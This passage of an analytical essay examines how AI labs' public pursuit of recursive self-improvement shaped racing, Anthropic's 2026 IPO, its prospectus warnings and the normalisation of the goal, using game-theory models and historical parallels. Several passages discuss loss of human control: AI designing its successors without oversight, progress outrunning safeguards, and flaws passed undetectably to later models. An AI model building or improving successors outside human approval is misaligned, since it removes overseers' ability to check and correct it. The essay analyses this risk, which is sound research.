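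If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in the stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Announcements have the most influence in this range. Greater weight on future profits and faster safety research both favour pacing, but both firms may still race even when safety research is very fast.

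The firms in the model care only about profits, so they tolerate a lot of danger. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The firms then do better by pacing together than by racing together only if the risk exceeds 5% a year. The public would presumably want them to slow down at a far lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

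Their most relevant result for the labs is that the longer a firm can hide new capabilities from rivals, the more tempting it is to break an agreement. A firm that keeps its new models internal at first can build up a lead before anyone responds, so hidden models make a slowdown harder to maintain. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model is the main source of the worry about information, also conceded that secrecy can hinder trust between teams that need an agreement.

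In these models, the information that helps is about what each lab's internal systems can do. A target date gives rivals very little of that information but still gives them reason to expect a race. Regular outside access to unreleased AI systems would help much more, as long as evaluators promptly told the other parties to an agreement when a lab exceeded its limits. Evaluators could do this without revealing how the lab had done it, which would avoid the sharing of methods that worries Burtsev.

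Some people doubt that any agreement of this kind is realistic. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that hoping for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful". He was imagining a world where the American and Chinese governments both believed in AGI. On his view, stating the goal more clearly would make an agreement less likely, because it would convince both governments of how much they stood to win. That follows if they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. But if they come to believe the warnings as well as the promises, they may conclude that either side's AI could bring disaster on both, and each would then have its own reason to want the other to stop.

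## How the goal was used to raise money

When a company announces that it is automating AI research, investors hear the announcement as well as rivals, and investors can fund the chips the work requires. Critics of open pursuit say that companies told investors self-improvement would give them a lasting lead, that investors funded them for that reason, and that the money sped up the work. If all of this is true, announcing the goal helped bring it about, whether or not any rival reacted.

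Anthropic is the best company for testing whether AI companies used the goal of recursive self-improvement to raise money, because two of its pitches to investors are available. An early one leaked in 2023, and Anthropic had to publish a far longer one in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### The 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's slide deck for its next funding round. The company wanted to build a model ten times as capable as the best AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

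That is a promise of a lasting lead, but the published extracts don't explain why the lead would last. The company with the best model might use it to build the next one, which would be self-improvement, or it might earn the most money and buy the most chips. Anthropic did describe its planned model as an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", but TechCrunch took this as a reference to constitutional AI. In that method, a model learns by criticising its own answers against written principles, which is far less than designing its successor.

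Anthropic gave the public a different reason for building the same models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a July 2023 profile, reports that the company believed it could not lead on safety through theory and papers alone and had to build advanced models itself. The two reasons are compatible, but they support different choices when safety and speed conflict. Five months after the deck leaked, Anthropic published its promise to pause. If it had kept that promise, it could easily have lost the lead it had offered investors.

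The deck's forecast of a lasting lead has not come true so far. Amodei said in November 2026 that the leading American labs were rarely more than a few months apart, and thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter before its Opus 5.5 model put it back in front. The forecast could still prove right, because it was about the model generations after 2026.

### Claude building Claude in the prospectus

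On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must submit before they first sell shares to the public. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. In its June essay, Anthropic had used the same phrase for a future in which agents build and train models themselves and Claude continuously improves Claude. If thezvi is right, Anthropic has now explicitly linked self-improvement to competitive advantage, a link that readers of the 2023 deck had to guess at.

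Anthropic backed the plan with figures. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase in September, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The conservative outlet The Blaze reports in *Anthropic files IPO paperwork as company jockeys for AI dominance amid losses* (2026) that Anthropic attributed its recent success to employees' heavy use of Claude to develop Claude.

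The 45-fold figure may well be accurate, but it could easily mislead an investor, because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up only about twofold.

The company also listed advantages unrelated to self-improvement. newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the founders presented their devotion to the company's mission as a key competitive advantage, because it attracts talented staff. The company was also much less sure of its lead than in 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes its warning that it competes for computing power with businesses that have "significantly greater financial resources". The company added that its success depended in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that any given training run might fail.

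Anthropic warned just as directly that progress from AI research done by AI could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also said models could pass on flaws to later models that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

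Anthropic went further a week later, when it amended the prospectus. ifeng's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reproduces a new passage in which the company admits that it had not promptly noticed a large rise in its pace of development, and might again notice one only afterwards. Anthropic also said it might soon reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and said that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

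In the amendment, Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this became technically possible. "Closing the loop" is consistent with that expectation only if people stay involved in the process. Anthropic was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge. Investors hoping for full RSI were buying shares in a company that did not expect to be able to deliver it safely.

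### Revenue or self-improvement

On 18 November, Anthropic and some of its shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and similar awards. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic received all but about $2 billion of the proceeds, before fees. The shares closed at $97 on their first day.

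Investors could have paid that much without considering self-improvement, because Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast. By the end of October, revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. HeadTopics attributes the growth to demand for Claude, especially the coding agent Claude Code.

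One way to compare the explanations is to divide each of the year's valuations by revenue at the time. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* gives the two earlier valuations, and Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the revenue for those quarters. The table uses four times each quarter's revenue as the annual figure.

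| 2026 | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $19 billion | 20 |
| May | $965 billion | $46 billion | 21 |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

Between May and November, Anthropic published its long essay on self-improvement, its estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research, and the prospectus. If investors had begun to pay extra for the prospect of RSI, the ratio of price to revenue should have risen, but it fell slightly. The comparison is rough, partly because shares in AI companies were falling that autumn, which could have hidden a rise in enthusiasm. Investors would also pay a price as high as nineteen times revenue only if they expected years of further growth. They might have expected this partly because Claude was helping to build better versions of itself.

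Investors reacted strongly to ordinary financial news. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in roughly a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning Amodei announced the delay to the next model. Shareholders who had bought mainly to win a race to self-improvement should have disliked that news.

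Analysts who commented on the sale mostly discussed it in business terms. In June, PitchBook (2026) had assessed Anthropic on measures such as revenue per dollar of capital, and complained that the company had not yet generated cash overall. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, which researches new share listings, told Reuters that investors were questioning valuations in a way they had not a few months earlier.

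Kat Liu of the research firm IPOX came closest to the critics' explanation when she said that investors would pay a premium for companies they thought could become "long-term leaders in AI". Those investors could equally be betting on self-improvement or on loyal customers. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". He was describing what the company wanted from investors, who may have thought they were buying something else.

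Even the boldest figure in the prospectus doesn't depend on full RSI. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. To earn a large part of that, the company needs AI that can do office work, but the AI doesn't have to be able to design its own successor.

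Some buyers had other reasons. Index funds buy whatever is in the index they track, and the analytics firm Intropic expected their demand to equal about 28% of the shares on offer. Seven technology companies separately bought $26 billion of shares at the same price, led by Google and Nvidia with $10 billion each. Most of the seven sell chips or computing services, so they could gain from Anthropic's spending even if the shares did badly. Google's purchase also partly fulfilled an earlier commitment.

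The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the coding ability Anthropic sells also speeds up its own research. Investors who backed Anthropic for Claude Code's revenue were in a sense also funding partial recursive self-improvement, whether or not they knew it. They would have been doing so even if Anthropic had never used the term.

The critics' explanation works better for start-ups, which may have little revenue to show investors. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by the former Google researchers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, uses AI to design chips that could then train better AI. In January 2026, about two months after its launch, it announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Investors may have been drawn by the founders, who had already built a chip-design system at Google, but they were certainly not drawn by established sales. The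 sum was less than half a percent of what Anthropic's share sale raised. If investors' enthusiasm for self-improvement sped up the field, most of the effect must have come through the large labs, where it is hardest to tell whether investors were attracted by self-improvement or by revenue.

### How much of the money buys computing power

Anthropic said it would use the money for operating expenses, computing and infrastructure, staff and general corporate purposes, so buyers could not tell exactly how much would go to each. But its accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, a little over half of its operating costs. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity alone, which helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings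 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that, as of 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, roughly four times the company's spending rate in the first half of 2026. Much of the rest is spread over the years to 2045.

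Anthropic expected to raise about $104.8 billion after fees from the share sale and the private placement. That would pay the bill for about a year and a half at the coming year's rate, but it is less than an eighth of the total. Customers will have to provide most of the rest unless the company borrows or sells more shares.

Anthropic was not short of cash when it sold the shares. thezvi points out that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131 billion. The company therefore didn't need the November money to keep its research going. The money does more to help it place orders years in advance. Chip makers and data centre builders accept such orders only if they believe the customer will be able to pay, and they are more likely to believe this of a customer with easy access to the stock market.

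Some of this computing power will go to running Claude for Anthropic's customers rather than to research. The size of the research share is already disputed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, put a list of complaints to Amodei that included "massive" internal spending on computing to speed up AI research.

The money Anthropic raised in November can't explain the speed-up that METR measured, because the share sale came after the period METR assessed. Having money also doesn't force a company to move fast, since Anthropic announced the delay to its next model eleven days after its shares began trading. The money should affect speed later, as new data centres open, and the effect will depend on how much of their capacity Anthropic gives to research.

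It is less clear that openness about self-improvement brought in the money. The ratios in the table suggest that a company reporting the same revenue would probably have raised a similar amount if it had kept quiet about RSI. Companies could also have told private investors about the goal confidentially, so public openness mainly changed who else knew about it.

### A warning that buyers can sue over

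American law gives companies a reason to be more careful in a prospectus than in an essay. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not forecasts made in a company's initial public offering.

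Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, also read the document before investors do. They may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before publication. Its admission about failing to notice faster progress appeared only in the public amendment of 2 November. The timing alone doesn't show whether the regulator asked for the admission, METR's assessment prompted it, or Anthropic decided on its own to add it.

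None of the companies' other statements about self-improvement have gone through a process like this. Readers who relied on Anthropic's understated August risk report, for example, had no comparable right to sue. In this respect, Anthropic is more accountable for the prospectus than any lab is for its other statements about RSI. The document that critics cite as proof that Anthropic was selling self-improvement is also the one in which it had the strongest legal reason to describe the dangers.

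But the threat of a lawsuit also makes companies list far too many risks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Lawyers have good reason to add another warning, since it costs very little to include and could prevent an expensive lawsuit. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX earlier in the year. The list's length is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. The company's admission that it had missed a change in its own pace is better evidence, because a standard list of risks would not include it.

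Investors can also dismiss what they read. Byron Deeter of Bessemer Venture Partners, which had already invested in Anthropic, said in September that people were "just reacting to a draft", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. He praised the company for making such unusual disclosures so early. The warning is unlikely to have made money harder to raise if one of the company's own backers saw it as a sign of good management.

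Securities law is meant to protect shareholders, and this shapes what a company tells them. Anthropic wrote that AI progress might outrun its safeguards, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business". Someone who was harmed by an AI system but owned no shares would have no claim under the 1933 Act. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

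Shareholders who took the warnings seriously could do little after buying. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, so outside investors can't outvote them to demand a slower or faster pace. This also gives the founders some freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

### Whether self-improvement is a sales story

Some critics don't think this money is financing an intelligence explosion, because they don't expect one. The artist and AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio, among others, regards self-improvement as a story that helps to sell AI. Similarly, ifeng describes sceptics who see the prospectus as part disclosure and part promotion, because they think a warning that a company may soon build a self-improving model is also a very good advertisement for its shares.

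If they are right, investors would lose money and companies would build data centres that they could not use profitably, which is a different harm from the one most safety researchers fear. Anthropic would still have to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. Legislators would also have spent time on bans and monitoring schemes for a distant danger instead of on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

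After METR's assessment, it is hard to maintain that nothing real lies behind the story, but a more modest version of this view is still defensible. AI can make its developers considerably faster without ever leading to recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic can still describe a useful coding tool as a step towards it. Nobody outside the company can disprove that description yet, because it is about the future.

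Misdirected money can also speed up AI progress. If investors pay for a data centre because they believe an exaggerated story about how far self-improvement goes, researchers can still use its chips to train stronger models and advance the work on self-improvement.

If investors lose faith, the race could slow without AI companies becoming more careful. Reuters reported in October that analysts expected the companies' valuations to fall as investors grew uneasy about the debt behind the boom. A sharp fall would make chips and staff harder to pay for, and could slow the race more than any promise the companies have made. But OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power even when investors were eager to fund the company, and a lab that had to cut its spending would probably first protect the products that brought in money.

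## Whether the goal came to seem normal and inevitable

After several years of hearing AI companies discuss self-improving AI, people might come to see it as normal, or as inevitable. These beliefs are easy to confuse because either can lead people to stop resisting, but something can be normal without being inevitable, as smoking in offices was in 1955. Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, writes that he has lost sleep over the risks, yet he considers the technology inevitable. Helen Toner of the think tank CSET finds it far from normal. Transformer quotes her saying that the attempt to fully automate AI research deserves a "what the fuck" reaction.

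People who find the work ordinary may need to hear about the danger, but those who think it inevitable, who may know the danger well, need a reason to believe that people can still prevent it.

### How a forecast makes itself true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. A forecast of Halley's comet, by contrast, has no effect on the comet's orbit. Merton added that whoever made the prophecy will point to the result as proof that they were right from the start.

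King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into steps. Somebody has to find the forecast credible, perhaps because of the forecaster's reputation or because others already rely on it. They then have to act on it, and their actions have to affect the outcome. Those actions must also push the outcome towards the forecast, because some forecasts defeat themselves. Merton called these "suicidal prophecies". For example, if a warning of a traffic jam sends enough drivers down other roads, the jam never forms.

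Defenders of openness hope that a company's warning about RSI will prompt people to prevent the disaster it describes. Critics fear that publishing a target date for RSI will attract money, staff and rivals, which would help make the prediction come true. OpenAI has published both a date and a warning, so both effects could be happening at once.

A forecast can also come true because people judge the result generously. King and Mertens describe a teacher who expects a student to do well. She might give him harder work, so that he learns more, or just mark his essays more kindly. OpenAI could have met its September 2026 deadline for a research intern in either way. The deadline may have spurred OpenAI to build a better system, but the company also defined "intern" late and judged for itself whether the system qualified. The more loosely companies use the term RSI, the easier it is for a forecast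 of RSI to come true by definition.

Later scholars applied the idea to technology. Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, argued in 1993 that once people accept a technical promise as achievable, it becomes a requirement, and engineers who fall behind have to explain why. Moore's law, a common example, began in 1965 as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps based on it, and each supplier tried to keep to the schedule because it expected the others to.

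Promises can't change what is technically possible, though, including whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find. Belief can change only whether people attempt RSI, how soon, and with how much money. Inflated promises may even slow a technology down. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares superintelligence with fusion energy, which he has long supported. He argues that hype draws money away from the hard engineering problems and into quick wins.

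### From a red line to a job title

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had started the year before. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a ban on AI that could copy or improve itself, including by building new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic about it, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

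Partial RSI does not cross this red line, because a lab's staff both approve the work and help with it. Full RSI does, even if a manager approves it, because the scientists asked for human assistance as well as approval. Field and colleagues quote the red line without the word "assistance", which makes it much weaker, because approval alone would then be enough.

Two years later, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop called "AI with Recursive Self-Improvement" in Rio de Janeiro. The workshop's site described recursive self-improvement as "no longer a speculative vision" and listed Meta and the Chinese company Tencent as sponsors. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers for the workshop, including one on automating AI research and another on agents that improve academic presentations.

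Academics had been wary of the subject only months earlier. In August or September 2025, one told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But some researchers had long treated self-improvement as an ordinary technical aim. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who sat on the workshop's organising committee, in 2003 proposed a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the change was an improvement.

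The workshop's official ICLR abstract lists five themes for papers and omits safety, while the workshop's own site lists six, including safety. The online magazine Foom reports that David Krueger, a co-author of the interview study, called the research "unconscionable" and complained that people were treating it like an arcane mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the workshop's organisers, agreed that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer. He said RSI was still at an early stage and that research on its safety would be very welcome.

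The term also appears in job advertisements. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* offers $295,000 to $445,000 a year, plus equity, to join the company's Recursive Self-Improvement team, which builds AI systems to speed up OpenAI's research and "ultimately conduct" it. The start-up Letta advertised its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Self-Improvement* role on an ordinary job board, under the heading "Solving Self-Improving Superintelligence".

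A company can treat RSI as a normal job and still pay people to address its dangers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* job offers a higher salary, $380,000 to $500,000, for work on reducing the risk of losing control. That work includes developing ways to check that companies comply with possible future safety agreements.

The scientists behind the red line also turned to other dangers. Their 2026 London declaration concentrated on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that people with little technical skill could gain some of the hacking abilities of governments within a year. They still described loss of control as a broader challenge ahead, but it was no longer their main concern.

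Growing used to a danger can be a mistake or a sensible response to experience. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had repeatedly seen damage to the seals on its booster rockets, and each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. Biologists, by contrast, paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 for fear of creating new diseases, then relaxed their rules after years of work had produced none. Experience with AI-written code is reassuring about code that people can check, but much less so about research that nobody can check.

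### Whether statements or useful tools caused the change

Useful tools probably did the most to make the work ordinary. Shivam's *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems* connects companies' new interest in RSI with AI systems that write and debug parts of their own development software. ICLR hosted a workshop on self-improving models in April 2025, six months before OpenAI announced its target dates. The organizers called for practical work on subjects such as synthetic data and software agents. The site for the 2026 workshop cites seven papers and project pages about methods, but no company announcements of goals.

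The companies' statements probably did more to spread the name. OpenAI could have called its RSI team the research tools team, and a researcher who works on memory for AI agents doesn't need to call that work recursive self-improvement. Field and colleagues found that leaders at the labs encouraged staff to discuss the subject, while one lab researcher thought academics might lose funding for doing so. When rich and successful companies use a term openly, academics have less reason to fear ridicule for using it. But the tools were improving over the same months, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the new respectability came from the companies.

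The name matters because it used to imply danger. If RSI can mean an agent that improves presentations, a red line against RSI sounds like a ban on useful software. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that a near-term threshold such as automated AI research might prove "not that big of a deal" when AI reached it, and that a ban could do harm. But familiarity with the term has also helped opponents of RSI, because legislators who proposed to ban or monitor it could use language that the companies had already made public.

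### "It will happen anyway"

Inevitability is central to Clune's case for his work, though he gives other reasons, including its possible benefits and automated safety research. He believes that people will invent self-improving AI "one way or another", and concludes that he should help make it as safe as possible. In his essay, he gives no evidence for this belief and doesn't say when it will happen. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence argue similarly that China will build it if the United States doesn't.

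If someone is certain to build self-improving AI, a more careful team has a good argument for trying to build it first. Suppose nine teams are trying, one of them is certain to succeed, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whichever one does. A tenth team would be more careful, with a risk of 10%. If it joins and all ten teams are equally likely to finish first, the risk falls from 20% to 19%.

Suppose instead that success is uncertain, and each team independently has a 10% chance of succeeding within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 61% with nine teams and 65% with ten. The total risk is about 12.3% without the careful team and 12.4% with it, because its care does not quite make up for the extra chance that somebody succeeds. The careful team would have to get its own risk down to about 8% before joining reduced the total. The example leaves out any safety methods that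 the careful team shares with the others, which could lower the total risk enough to justify joining. But a founder who relies on inevitability has to be nearly certain that others will succeed.

These numbers also show why the goal looks inevitable to each team. If one team gave up, the chance of success would fall only from 65% to 61%, so its members can truthfully say that stopping would change little. If all ten gave up, the chance would fall to zero. Each team continues because it expects the others to, just as each depositor in Merton's story rushes to the bank because the others do.

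Clune believes that somebody will build self-improving AI regardless, and he makes this more likely by acting on it. His company added one more team to the field, and he wants "the best and brightest minds" to work on the technology. Other founders can now cite companies like his as evidence for the same belief. If somebody does build it, the believers will seem to have been right, and nobody will be able to tell how much they contributed to the outcome.

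Even if RSI is bound to arrive, people can still affect when it does. A researcher skilled enough to make it safer is probably also skilled enough to speed it up. Speeding it up would be harmful if Amodei is right that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

The philosopher Karl Popper also called the influence of forecasts on events the "Oedipus effect", as Biggs recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). In the Greek myth, a king hears that his son will kill him and abandons the baby. Years later the son meets his father, doesn't recognise him, and kills him. AI companies have a similar history. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with powerful AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. Both groups hoped to make the technology safer, but each added another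 company to the competition to build the most advanced AI.

### Alexandr Wang's objection

TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that on 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's announcement of a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

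Yet he also wrote in his first post that "Superintelligence is arriving". The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he thought the technical problems of making AI more capable were probably solved, and that he expected AI to automate AI research. The two positions are consistent if he thinks the technology is nearly certain but people can still choose how much control to give it. In that case, he rejects less of the argument from inevitability than he first seems to.

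Wang said little about what the industry should do instead. Common Dreams reports that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international deal with China.

Wang came closest to a proposal when he mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all labs, including Meta's own, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people instead of RSI. Outsiders could check this if labs reported how they divide their computing power, as Anthropic has suggested. But Meta already makes its money from services with billions of users, so the rule might hurt Meta less than it would hurt a company whose position depends on having the best model.

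In June 2025 Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", comparing the moment to crossing the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. A year later, and before Wang's denial, Anthropic wrote that RSI "is not inevitable", as the technology site Stuff notes. By late 2026 the companies justified carrying on less by claiming that RSI was certain than by arguing that rivals would carry on if they stopped.

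Merton would probably not have expected Wang's post to change much. He thought a self-fulfilling prophecy ends only when people give up the belief behind it, but doubted that education and good will were enough to make them do so. One of his examples was American trade unions that excluded Black workers because they considered them strikebreakers. Many of those workers could enter the industry only by taking strikers' jobs, which seemed to prove the unions right. Strikebreaking almost disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black workers. For an AI lab, the equivalent would be restraint that rivals can see, such as Anthropic's delay of its next model, because it gives them evidence that others won't always press on.

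### Whether forecasts moved earlier

Two results count against the idea that the companies' announcements convinced people that the goal was near. If the companies' target dates had made powerful AI seem closer, forecasters should have moved their estimates earlier after October 2025. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it stood at August 2028 and about 1,800 people had made forecasts. Investors also did not pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as the company said more about self-improvement.

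The Metaculus question is a poor match for RSI, though. It requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. None of this requires the system to do AI research, and the date could slip just because nobody runs one system through all the tests. The median date also measures when people expect something to happen, not how sure they are that it will. A forecaster can make her estimate two years later and still think the result is inevitable.

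Most specialists already took RSI seriously before OpenAI announced its dates, so the announcement could have persuaded few of them that it was possible. Only two of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed just before the announcement clearly dismissed RSI. But specialists did not agree that it was imminent. Transformer reports that in March 2026, months after the announcement, Ajeya Cotra of METR still saw only a 10% chance of full automation by the end of that year.

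Public opinion had more room to shift. In the Yahoo poll that ended the day before OpenAI's announcement, 61% of Americans thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. A later poll would have to repeat that question to show whether the companies had changed their minds.

### The American supersonic airliner

A country can leave a race after its president has publicly entered it, as the United States did with the supersonic airliner. On 5 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner better than any other country's. Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde six months earlier, and the American airline Pan Am had just taken options to buy it. Kennedy's announcement, like OpenAI's target dates, was a public commitment to a difficult technical goal that rivals were also pursuing.

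Because the project was public, opponents had something definite to attack and plenty of time to organise. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months to test whether people would tolerate sonic booms. About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. The government was paying most of the development costs, so opponents could also fight the project each time Congress voted on its funding.

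In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, the Senate by 51 to 46, and the company never finished a prototype. Supporters had warned that Europe would capture a valuable market, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes. The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

The government was open about its goal for years, but the public did not see some of the best evidence about whether it was worth pursuing. The physicist Richard Garwin led a review of the airliner for the White House, which kept his panel's critical report secret. Garwin testified against the project in 1970, but the report was not made public until after Congress had voted. Readers of Anthropic's understated August risk report were in a similar position, knowing the goal but lacking some of the evidence.

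AI differs from the airliner in the two ways that matter most to opponents, funding and time. Congress ended the airliner by refusing to pay for it, and President Nixon, who wanted the plane, could not make Congress spend the money. AI labs use private money, so Congress would have to pass a law against their work, and Trump could veto it. Opponents of the airliner also had almost eight years between the announcement and the vote. OpenAI announced its dates about 29 months before its target month for an automated researcher.

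The airliner was also easier to give up. An unfinished aeroplane earns nothing, whereas each step towards RSI can give a lab a better product and faster research. Sonic booms rattle windows across a city, but people outside a data centre notice nothing unless something goes wrong. We also can't tell from one cancelled project how often governments abandon races they have announced. Kennedy had also set a date for landing on the Moon, and Congress funded that programme until it succeeded.
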